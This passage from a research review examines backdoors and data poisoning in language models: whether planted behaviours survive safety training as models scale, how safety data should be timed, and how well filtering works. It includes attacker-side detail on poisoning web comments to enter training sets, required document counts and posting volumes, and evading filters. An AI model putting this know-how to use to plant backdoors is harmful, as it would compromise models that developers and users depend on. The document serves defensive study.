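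At the highest poison rate, models of all sizes learned the preference about equally well, so the difference afterwards must come from how much of it they kept. The decline with size isn't perfectly regular, since the 1.3-billion-parameter model kept more than the 709-million one at every rate. Each score comes from 20 test questions for each of three pairs of names, so a difference of a point or two means little. The percentages are very rough at the lowest rate, where the smallest model's preference had initially risen by only 3 points.

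The same pattern appeared when Graf and colleagues wrote the poison as plain questions and answers, and when they removed all conversational labels. Without labels, about half of the rise remained in the smallest model and none remained in the largest.

Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend for a command planted in the pretraining data of their command-line agents. In every configuration, attack success after clean post-training rose with model size. Given 32 attempts at each prompt and the most effective kind of poisoned text, the smallest model seldom ran the planted command, while the largest ran it on most prompts. They suggest that larger models better retain rare associations through post-training.

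In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025), an ordinary backdoor mostly survived two rounds of later fine-tuning in a model with half a billion parameters, but hardly survived in one with 1.5 billion. A backdoor designed to withstand clean training survived in both models.

| Study | Model sizes | Stage of poisoning | Planted behaviour | Later clean training | Result in larger models |
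|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger and colleagues | Claude family | Fine-tuning | Insecure code or hostile replies, with trigger | Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | More survival |
| Zhang and colleagues | 604M–7B | Pretraining | Gibberish or leaked instructions, with trigger; biased claims, without | Supervised fine-tuning, then preference training | More leaking, no clear trend otherwise |
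| Graf and colleagues | 65M–1.3B | Pretraining | Preference for a name, no trigger | Supervised fine-tuning on chat and safety data | Less survival |
| Hu and colleagues | 0.6B–4B | Pretraining | Running a command, with trigger | Supervised fine-tuning, preference training, reinforcement learning | Higher final success |
| Sanderson and colleagues | 1.7B–8B | Fine-tuning | Complying with harmful requests, with trigger | Preference training on harmlessness data | Almost none at any size |
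| *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* | 0.5B–1.5B | After pretraining | Ordinary backdoor | Two rounds of fine-tuning | Less survival |

### Which differences could explain the conflict

The different ranges of model sizes don't explain the disagreement. Graf and colleagues saw survival fall between 260 million and 1.3 billion parameters, while Hu and colleagues saw success rise between 600 million and 1.7 billion. Because these ranges overlap, a trend that reversed with size would have to reverse at different sizes in the two studies.

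The amount of poison doesn't explain it either. Graf and colleagues kept the poison rate the same across model sizes, so their largest model trained on 20 times as much poison as their smallest. If anything, that should have helped the preference survive in the largest model. Two of their models also trained on roughly the same amount of poison: the 65-million-parameter model at the 0.01% rate (260,000 tokens) and the 709-million-parameter model at the 0.001% rate (280,000 tokens). Fine-tuning reduced the rise in the preference from 9.5 points to 5.5 in the smaller model and from 11.1 to 1.5 in the larger.

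A more promising explanation is that some of the studies don't separate how well a model learns a behaviour from how much of it survives later training. If a small model learns a behaviour on 20% of prompts and keeps half of that, while a large one learns it on 90% and keeps a third, the final rates are 10% and 30%. The large model seems to retain more, even though it lost a larger share. Hu and colleagues could barely detect their backdoor before post-training, so they couldn't measure what share of it survived. Its success rate hardly changed between the first stage of post-training and the last, so any large loss must have happened in the first stage.

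In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, only the smallest model reliably learned the ordinary backdoor. The backdoor may have survived poorly in the larger model partly because that model had learned it less reliably.

Graf and colleagues avoided this problem, but two other features of their design could exaggerate the decline. They fine-tuned every model with the same learning rate, so the clean data may have overwritten more in the larger models. They also asked about the two names in the format of the poisoned text before fine-tuning, but in an ordinary chat format afterwards. Larger models may tie the preference more closely to the original format, so some of it could remain without appearing in the chat test. Similarly, the misalignment that Dubiński and colleagues found came back with a coding template. Testing the fine-tuned models in the original format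 as well would show whether any of the preference remains there.

The later training probably matters too. Zhang and colleagues planted a similar bias at the same 0.1% rate in models of similar size, and it clearly survived at every size. They spread their poison over as many as 100 comparisons, whereas each model in the later study had a single pair of names. The 709-million-parameter model was therefore trained on more than ten times as much poison per comparison as any of Zhang and colleagues' models, yet it kept almost none of the preference. This suggests that the clean data or the fine-tuning settings explain the difference, though nobody has tested this by swapping the later training between the two studies.

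The way an attacker writes or trains the poison can matter as much as size. In most configurations Hu and colleagues tested, one style of poisoned text left a much stronger backdoor after post-training than another. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* compares this result with its own and concludes that the attacker's training method affects how much of a backdoor survives clean post-training. A size trend measured with one kind of poison may therefore not hold for another.

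### Why low interference can help or hinder removal

In the theory of Huang and colleagues, a wide network keeps a rare feature because updates from common tasks fade once the network performs those tasks well. The theory applies equally to useful rare features and those an attacker planted. Safety training is another set of tasks. If a backdoored model already refuses every harmful request that lacks the trigger, it makes almost no error on ordinary refusal examples, so those examples produce almost no update and the backdoor remains.

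Low interference can protect a planted behaviour from training on unrelated tasks, but not from safety examples that trigger it. When a safety example triggers the behaviour, the model makes a large error, and the resulting update acts directly on the features responsible.

A small calculation shows how much this could matter. Let z be the log-odds of the planted response, meaning the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of a normal response. Suppose that z is −5 on ordinary inputs, which corresponds to a probability of 0.7%, and that the trigger adds 8, which gives z = 3 and a probability of 95%. Each time the model trains on a normal response, every term that contributed to z falls by

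η × p

where η is the learning rate and p is the probability that the model currently gives to the planted response. Suppose also that some other cue adds 8 to z, as a German question would for the German backdoor. With η = 0.1, the number of updates needed to bring attack success down to 50% depends on the safety data as follows.

| Safety examples | Initial probability of the planted response | Updates needed |
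|---|---|---|
| Contain the trigger | 95% | About 20 |
| Contain another cue for the same response | 95% | About 130 |
| Contain neither | 0.7% | About 28,000 |

Examples with neither cue reduce the triggered response only because ordinary and triggered inputs share the starting value of −5. Training on these examples lowers that value, which lowers the triggered response too. But p shrinks as the value falls, so each further example has less effect.

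The numbers are invented, but the gap resembles the one in Souly and colleagues' experiments. About 100 German questions considerably weakened the German backdoor in GPT-3.5, while removing the harmful backdoor from Llama took up to 100,000 unrelated instructions. The models, behaviours and learning rates all differed, and the calculation leaves out the accidental interference that seems to have removed the Llama backdoor. It does explain how corrective examples without the trigger could work so quickly, because the model got them wrong at first.

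Model size could affect this calculation in two ways. If a larger model learns more from each example, all the numbers in the last column fall by the same factor. If it also represents triggered and ordinary inputs more separately, lowering the planted response on ordinary inputs does less to lower it on triggered ones. In the extreme case where the two representations share nothing, only examples with the trigger would have any effect. A larger model could then lose a backdoor faster than a smaller one when the safety data include the trigger, but keep it longer when they don't.

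This account fits several of the results above. Hubinger and colleagues and Hu and colleagues studied backdoors whose triggers were presumably absent from the safety data, and larger models retained those backdoors better. Sanderson and colleagues used safety data that covered the kind of request their backdoor exploited, and attack success fell to nearly zero at every model size. Graf and colleagues planted a preference that had no trigger, so ordinary chat data was more likely to change it, and the larger models lost more of it.

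Other results fit the theory less well. Zhang and colleagues saw no clear size trend for biased claims, which also had no trigger. The ordinary backdoor in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* had a trigger, and the larger model lost more of the backdoor. Sorting the studies after seeing their results also makes the fit look better than it is. Researchers could test the theory directly by planting the same backdoor in models of several sizes until it is equally strong in all of them. They would then fine-tune copies of each model on safety data that contains the trigger, a related cue or neither, with a learning rate suited to each model's size. The theory predicts that larger models would lose more of the backdoor than smaller ones when the data contains the trigger, and less when it contains neither.

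### What safety data need to cover

If these arguments are right, the variety of safety data matters more than its volume. Developers can include many situations in which a planted behaviour might appear, even if they don't know its trigger. The German experiment suggests that covering the behaviour may be enough without covering the trigger. Covering behaviours is also more practical, because there are far fewer kinds of serious misbehaviour than possible triggers.

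Later safety training helps only if its examples make the model show the behaviour. A chat model that already refuses openly harmful requests learns little from thousands more. Training should do more if it uses requests the model still handles badly, such as disguised requests, unfamiliar formats and tasks in which it acts on a computer rather than writing text. In the work by Hu and colleagues, later training missed the behaviour. It taught the agents to refuse harmful requests and use a command line well, but probably included nothing to show that the planted command was wrong. The agents' commands on ordinary tasks looked normal throughout, so that training had no error to correct.

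Safety training can miss part of an untriggered behaviour in the same way. This seems to have happened with the refusal training in the alignment-pretraining study by Tice and colleagues.

### How much safety training is enough

Corrective examples bring diminishing returns when they resemble cases the model already handles well, so adding more of them is a poor substitute for covering other kinds of cases. In GPT-3.5, the first 100 corrective examples had a large effect, but 1,000 did not remove the behavior completely. A trigger that rarely works can still matter if an attacker can try it many times.

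More safety training may even make its effects less stable. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) calls language models elastic because later fine-tuning tends to pull them back towards their behaviour after pretraining. The effect appeared in models with up to 72 billion parameters and was stronger in larger ones. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) summarises the theory, which is that pretraining influences the model far more than safety training because it uses so much more text. In the 2024 experiments, models trained on more safety data behaved better at first but deteriorated faster when fine-tuned on harmful data. Larger models also declined faster at first and then more slowly.

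This could undo part of the benefit of safety training whenever someone fine-tunes the model again, but it wouldn't necessarily bring back a backdoor. A few hundred poisoned documents make up almost none of the pretraining text, so they should have almost no influence if influence depends on volume. If a backdoor does return, it is more likely because safety training never changed the features behind it.

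### When to introduce safety data

Safety training has to come after the last untrusted data, since it can't remove a behaviour that the model hasn't learned yet. In the three-stage experiments by Sanderson and colleagues, poison in the preference data lasted into the next stage better than poison from the stage before it. A developer who uses outside data for preference training therefore can't rely on earlier safety training.

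The learning rate at that point also matters. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama with a learning rate that fell steadily towards zero, poisoned examples at the end of training had much less effect than they did at a constant rate. Corrective examples should also have less effect when the learning rate is low, so a developer who saves them for the end of a declining schedule may need many more of them.

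Some developers have begun to add safety data during pretraining. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens, introducing safety data at the start of training, after 20% or after 60%. One model never received any. Until the safety data began, the models trained only on text rated as safe. The safety data included harmful web pages rewritten to explain the danger, and conversations in which an assistant refuses a request. One set of models also saw harmful text with a warning tag scattered through it, so that a special decoding method could later avoid continuations likely to produce the tag.

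With ordinary decoding, the models that started at 20% or 60% were generally the safest, both after pretraining and after instruction tuning. The model that saw only safe text was the least safe after pretraining. The differences were clearest after further fine-tuning on school mathematics, a kind of harmless training that often weakens refusals. After that fine-tuning, starting at about 20% worked best. With the special decoding method, starting at the beginning worked best, presumably because the model had longer to learn which text the tag goes with.

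An earlier start also meant more safety data, so the experiment doesn't fully separate timing from amount. But the models with the most safety data weren't the safest under ordinary decoding, so amount alone can't explain the results. Sam and colleagues suggest that safety data at the very beginning of training may compete with learning basic language, and that a model with stable concepts can learn safety more deeply.

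The interference theory only partly supports this. Updates from common text are strongest early in training, so safety lessons learned then should fade more than those learned later. But the model that received safety lessons from the beginning also received all the later ones, so losing the early lessons can't explain why it did worse than the model whose lessons started 20% of the way through training. All the models were the same size, so the study can't show whether the best starting point changes with scale.

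Sam and colleagues didn't plant any harmful behaviour, so their results measure how well safety training lasts, not how well it removes a backdoor. Low interference should help a rare refusal habit persist as much as it helps a rare backdoor. If a larger model keeps both, safety data in pretraining could make its refusals more durable on requests without the trigger, while leaving its response to the trigger unchanged.

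## What a fixed poison count means for data filtering

Later training removes a planted behaviour most reliably when the developer knows what to train against. Filtering out the poisoned text before training would avoid the need to identify the behaviour. But if a few hundred documents are enough to poison a model of any size, the filter has to be extremely thorough.

### How much a filter must catch

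If K poisoned documents enter the raw data and a filter catches a share r of them, K × (1 − r) remain. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents made models produce gibberish after a trigger, but 100 did not. A developer facing that attack would have to leave fewer than 250 poisoned documents in the data, and ideally no more than 100.

| Poisoned documents in the raw data | Share to catch to leave 250 | Share to catch to leave 100 |
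|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 75% | 90% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 99% |
| 100,000 | 99.75% | 99.9% |

The stricter column is safer to use for large models, because the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models began to respond after slightly more than 100 poisoned documents.

If a filter catches 90% of poisoned documents, an attacker only has to plant ten times as many. If poisoning instead required 0.1% of the training text, 10,000 documents would be too few to poison the 13-billion-parameter model, even without a filter.

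In the table, r is a fixed property of the filter. In practice, an attacker's documents probably resemble one another, so a filter may catch nearly all of them or almost none. Graf and colleagues assume that attackers can run publicly released filtering tools on their own text before posting it. A filter that catches 99% of the poison in a researcher's test could therefore miss most of a real attacker's documents.

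Thorough filters also remove clean text. At about 1,000 tokens per document, the 13-billion-parameter model's training set holds 260 million documents. A filter that wrongly removes 0.1% of them discards 260,000 clean documents. If it also removes 9,750 of 10,000 poisoned documents, only about one in 28 removed documents is poisoned.

Losing 0.1% of the text hardly matters if the errors are spread evenly, but it could matter a great deal if they are concentrated in one small subject. A developer could have people check the removed documents, which would take about 4,500 hours at a minute each. In a corpus 100 times as large, the same error rate would produce 26 million false alarms, which would take one person more than 200 years of full-time work to check, while the number of poisoned documents might not have grown.

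### A larger corpus takes in more of the web

Souly and colleagues argue that attacks get easier as models grow, because a larger dataset offers more places to put malicious text while the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs stays nearly constant. As a rough illustration, suppose developers drew their training text at random from DCLM-Pool, a public collection of pre-2023 web text containing 240 trillion tokens (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026, *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*). The 12 billion tokens for a 600-million-parameter model would be one part in 20,000 of the pool, so an attacker would need about 5 million poisoned documents in the pool to get 250 into the training set. For a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens, about 230,000 would be enough. Developers don't choose text at random, but they still have to use more of the available web text to build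 a larger training set.

Planted text also has to get through the steps that turn web pages into training data. Graf and colleagues estimated how often comments posted by an outsider would survive those steps. They found comment sections on 3.4% of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, the web archive behind most open training sets. They then simulated an attack by replacing the comments with poisoned ones in their own copies of the pages. The program that extracts text from web pages kept 71.9% of the poisoned comments. Of the pages with those comments, 5.5% passed the filters used for Dolma 3, an open training set. Multiplying the three figures gives an overall chance of about 0.13%.

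That small share is still about twice the share of Dolma 3's documents that come from Wikipedia (0.067%). An attacker would need about 190,000 attempts to get 250 poisoned pages into the final training set. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to a million attempts and consider that many feasible with automated posting.

The estimate of 190,000 attempts could be too high or too low. Most of those attempts would fail only because the page has no comments. An attacker who posted only on pages with comments would need about 6,300 attempts, if every page accepted the posts. But the simulated comments averaged 37.5 words, or perhaps 50 tokens, while the documents in the backdoor experiments averaged 1,680 tokens. If the threshold depends on the amount of poisoned text rather than the number of documents, the attacker would need more than 8,000 comments in the training set and over 6 million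 attempts. Nobody has tested whether 250 short comments can install a backdoor.

The filters removed 94.5% of the pages with poisoned comments, but they also removed 92.8% of the same kind of pages with their original comments, so they weren't detecting the poison itself. Poison made up almost as large a share of the text after filtering as before.

Graf and colleagues found that text placed through automated advertising doesn't reach the training data, because the stored page contains only an empty slot for the advertisement. They estimated the rate for comments using one filtering pipeline and didn't run live attacks, so the rate at other developers could be quite different.

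### Rare poison and rare knowledge

A filter based on rarity alone would remove 250 poisoned documents out of 260 million, but it would also remove useful documents about uncommon diseases or little-used programming languages. The interference theory predicts that a wide network trained without this filter would keep the useful rare features as well as the planted ones.

The theory also implies that wider networks lose more from such a filter, because they would have learned more of the rare material it removes. A narrow network would fail to learn most of that material even without the filter.

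The experiments by Mohri and colleagues fit this prediction, though they tested ordinary quality filters. They trained models of several sizes on 670 million tokens of raw web text and on five filtered versions of it. The filters were severe. One that imitates the RefinedWeb dataset kept 13% of the text, and one that imitates DCLM-Baseline kept 2.1%. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, never did as well when trained on the raw text as when trained on four of the filtered versions. Models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did better when trained on the raw text than on any of them.

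Large models could even benefit from documents with shuffled words. To explain this, Mohri and colleagues analyse a linear model much like the one in the interference theory. Once this model has enough capacity for every independent pattern in the data, bad data no longer interfere with good data.

But in this model, bad data stop harming other tasks because the network has room to learn the bad data too. If one of the tasks were a backdoor, the network would learn it perfectly, and the loss on clean text would not reveal it. Evidence that large models perform well despite junk data therefore doesn't show that they resist poisoning. Mohri and colleagues themselves expect a model to learn a false fact if the training text states it often enough.

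Their result could still encourage developers to filter less as they gain computing power. They project that training on raw text would overtake RefinedWeb-style filtering on all of DCLM-Pool at about 10³⁰ operations, roughly 2,000 times their estimate for the largest training run so far. In the pipeline that Graf and colleagues studied, dropping the filters after text extraction would let through about 18 times as many planted comments. In most of the experiments behind the projection, raw text helped only when the models trained on it repeatedly, and each pass would expose the model to the same poisoned documents again.

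### Filtering by content and source

The gibberish attack should be one of the easier ones for content filters to catch, because each document ends in hundreds of random tokens. Graf and colleagues found that having a language model rewrite web text, which some developers do to improve its quality, also removed this kind of poison. But it preserved about two-thirds of the false claims that favoured one company over another, because a faithful rewrite keeps the meaning.

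Some poisoned data contains nothing suspicious. Draganov and colleagues tested six main filters on answers that looked ordinary but passed on a hidden preference. The defender's knowledge ranged from only suspecting that someone might be poisoning the data to knowing the exact method and target. The researchers concluded that poisoning can survive such defences. Their attack used thousands of fine-tuning examples, so it doesn't show that a few hundred web pages could do the same in pretraining.

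Souly and colleagues also point to an attack in which a model learns a planted response to a trigger prompt, although neither appears in its training data. Searching the data for either would therefore find nothing.

Filters can instead use where text comes from and how often it recurs. Removing duplicate documents made no difference to the comment attack, presumably because each comment was on a different page. Graf and colleagues suggest treating comments separately from a page's main text, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post, and comparing copies of a page from different dates to find additions. They haven't tested how much poison these measures would remove.

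Limiting the number of documents from any one source would be particularly useful if an attack needs a fixed number of documents. With a limit of five, an attacker would need at least 50 sources to place 250 documents, however large the corpus. The filter wouldn't have to detect the poison. But an attacker could get around the limit by posting comments on thousands of unrelated sites, and the limit would also remove much of the material on subjects that only a few specialist sites cover.

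### Filtering by how a model learns

Other defences separate poisoned pictures from clean ones by how quickly an image classifier learns them. Zhao and Wressnegger (2025), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, deliberately train a model to be good at the backdoor and bad at everything else. They score each picture by

C × (1 − p)

where p is the probability that the model gives to the picture's label and C is a constant. A low score means that the model has learned the picture well.

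The HARVEY method starts with the half of the dataset that an ordinary model has learned best, which contains a high concentration of poison. It trains a new model on that half and makes that model unlearn the rest, then repeats the process with a selection that contains a higher share of poison each time. Next, it recovers clean pictures that it has wrongly set aside, and the final model trains only on the pictures judged clean. Attack success fell below 2% in every case. Most of the attacks poisoned 10% of the pictures. The tests covered three image classifiers but no language models. The classifiers differed in design and partly in dataset as well as in size, so the results don't show how size affects the method.

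Zhao and Wressnegger (2026), in *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy*, select clean examples directly. They add up the model's uncertainty about each image over many passes through the data and keep the images it stays uncertain about. This favours difficult, informative examples, so it should preserve more rare knowledge than a filter based on frequency. The experiments behind the selection rule used one image classifier, ResNet18, with 5% of the images poisoned, so they provide no evidence about language models or the effect of model size.

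Two differences make it doubtful that either method would work in pretraining. A language model typically sees each document only once, so learning speeds can't be compared over repeated passes. Poison is also far rarer in pretraining, so the half of the data that the model predicts best would be almost entirely clean text, such as menus and legal notices.

Difficulty may also be a misleading signal for filtering. Many of the gibberish documents appeared before the model had learned the backdoor, when they were still hard to predict, and random tokens stay hard to predict even afterwards. A filter that keeps difficult examples would keep these documents, while one that removes difficult examples would again remove rare knowledge.

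### Removing a known subject

Filtering has worked much better against knowledge that developers can describe in advance. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text about potentially dangerous biology from the pretraining data of 6.9-billion-parameter models. They compiled a list of technical terms from 24,453 labelled papers. Their strictest filter removed every document with at least two of the terms, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main pretraining stage.

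Filtering lowered the average score on two tests of hazardous biology from 39.7% to 29.9%, and on one of them the filtered model did no better than guessing. The average on general tests barely changed, from 56.1% to 55.5%. The filtered models also withstood 10,000 updates of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the removed kind of text, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after pretraining withstood. A less strict version of the filter, which passed flagged documents to a classifier for a second check, added less than 1% to the computation needed for training. However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information when the prompt supplied it.

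O'Brien and colleagues trained only one size of model. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They compared removing whole documents with removing only the medical tokens in them. An unfiltered model would need about 30 times less computing power to predict medical text as well as the largest model trained with document filtering, and more than 7,000 times less to match the largest model trained with token filtering. Both ratios grew with model size.

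In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) measured how easily someone could undo the filtering. They removed the documents ranked as most medical, which made up 20% of the training text, and then fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. They also tried adding suppression, in which every 50th update is followed by one that makes the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. The table shows how many million fine-tuning tokens were needed.

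| Model | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering and suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113M | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 224M | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 521M | 0.12 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
| 1,030M | 0.10 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

The advantage of token filtering over document filtering grew from 1.26-fold to 2.16-fold, but partly because the largest model's token filter was stricter. The trend for suppression is more convincing, because Glarou and Jaggi used a weaker setting in the largest model and it still needed 20 times as much fine-tuning as with document filtering alone. Even so, that fine-tuning used only 2.09 million tokens, about 0.01% of the number used in the model's pretraining.

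Document filtering therefore reduced medical ability more in larger models, but reversing the effect took slightly less text. We would expect both results if larger models learn more from each document, because they would lose more when medical text is removed and need less of it to catch up.

The same efficiency could eventually make filtering less effective. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that filtering misses, so the trend they found could reverse at larger sizes. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether larger models need more extensive filtering.

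### Why an unknown trigger is harder

Filtering out a subject can succeed even when the filter makes many mistakes. The best classifier that Rathi and Radford built disagreed with their reference labels on 11% of tokens, yet filtering still greatly reduced medical ability. A broad ability seems to draw on many documents, so removing most of them weakens it considerably. A backdoor, however, may need only a few hundred. If a filter missed 11% of 10,000 poisoned documents, 1,100 would remain, more than four times as many as Souly and colleagues needed for a backdoor.

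Harmful text without a trigger may be closer to the medical case. If its effect depends on its share of the data, a filter that removes 90% of it would cut that share about tenfold and should help somewhat.

Developers who want to remove a subject from training data have examples of it. O'Brien and colleagues could build their list from thousands of labelled papers and check the result with a test of biology. When a poison's trigger is unknown, the developer has no labelled examples, almost any unusual phrase could be the trigger, and it is hard to check whether the filter worked. An attacker can also revise the poison until it passes the filter, whereas people who write ordinary biology papers aren't trying to get past one.

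Developers could instead filter for the planted behaviour, as they can in corrective fine-tuning. This should catch documents that openly show a model obeying a harmful request, but it would miss attacks like the one in which every poisoned reply was just "Sure".

The poisoned documents that a filter catches may help developers counter the ones it misses. In the DETER experiments, suppression used only part of the removed medical text, but it also made the models worse at medical papers and exam questions from other sources. A developer who caught 90% of an attacker's documents could try training against them in the same way to weaken what the model learns from the remaining 10%. Nobody appears to have tried this with a backdoor, and it would work only if the missed documents shared the trigger or the behaviour of the caught ones.
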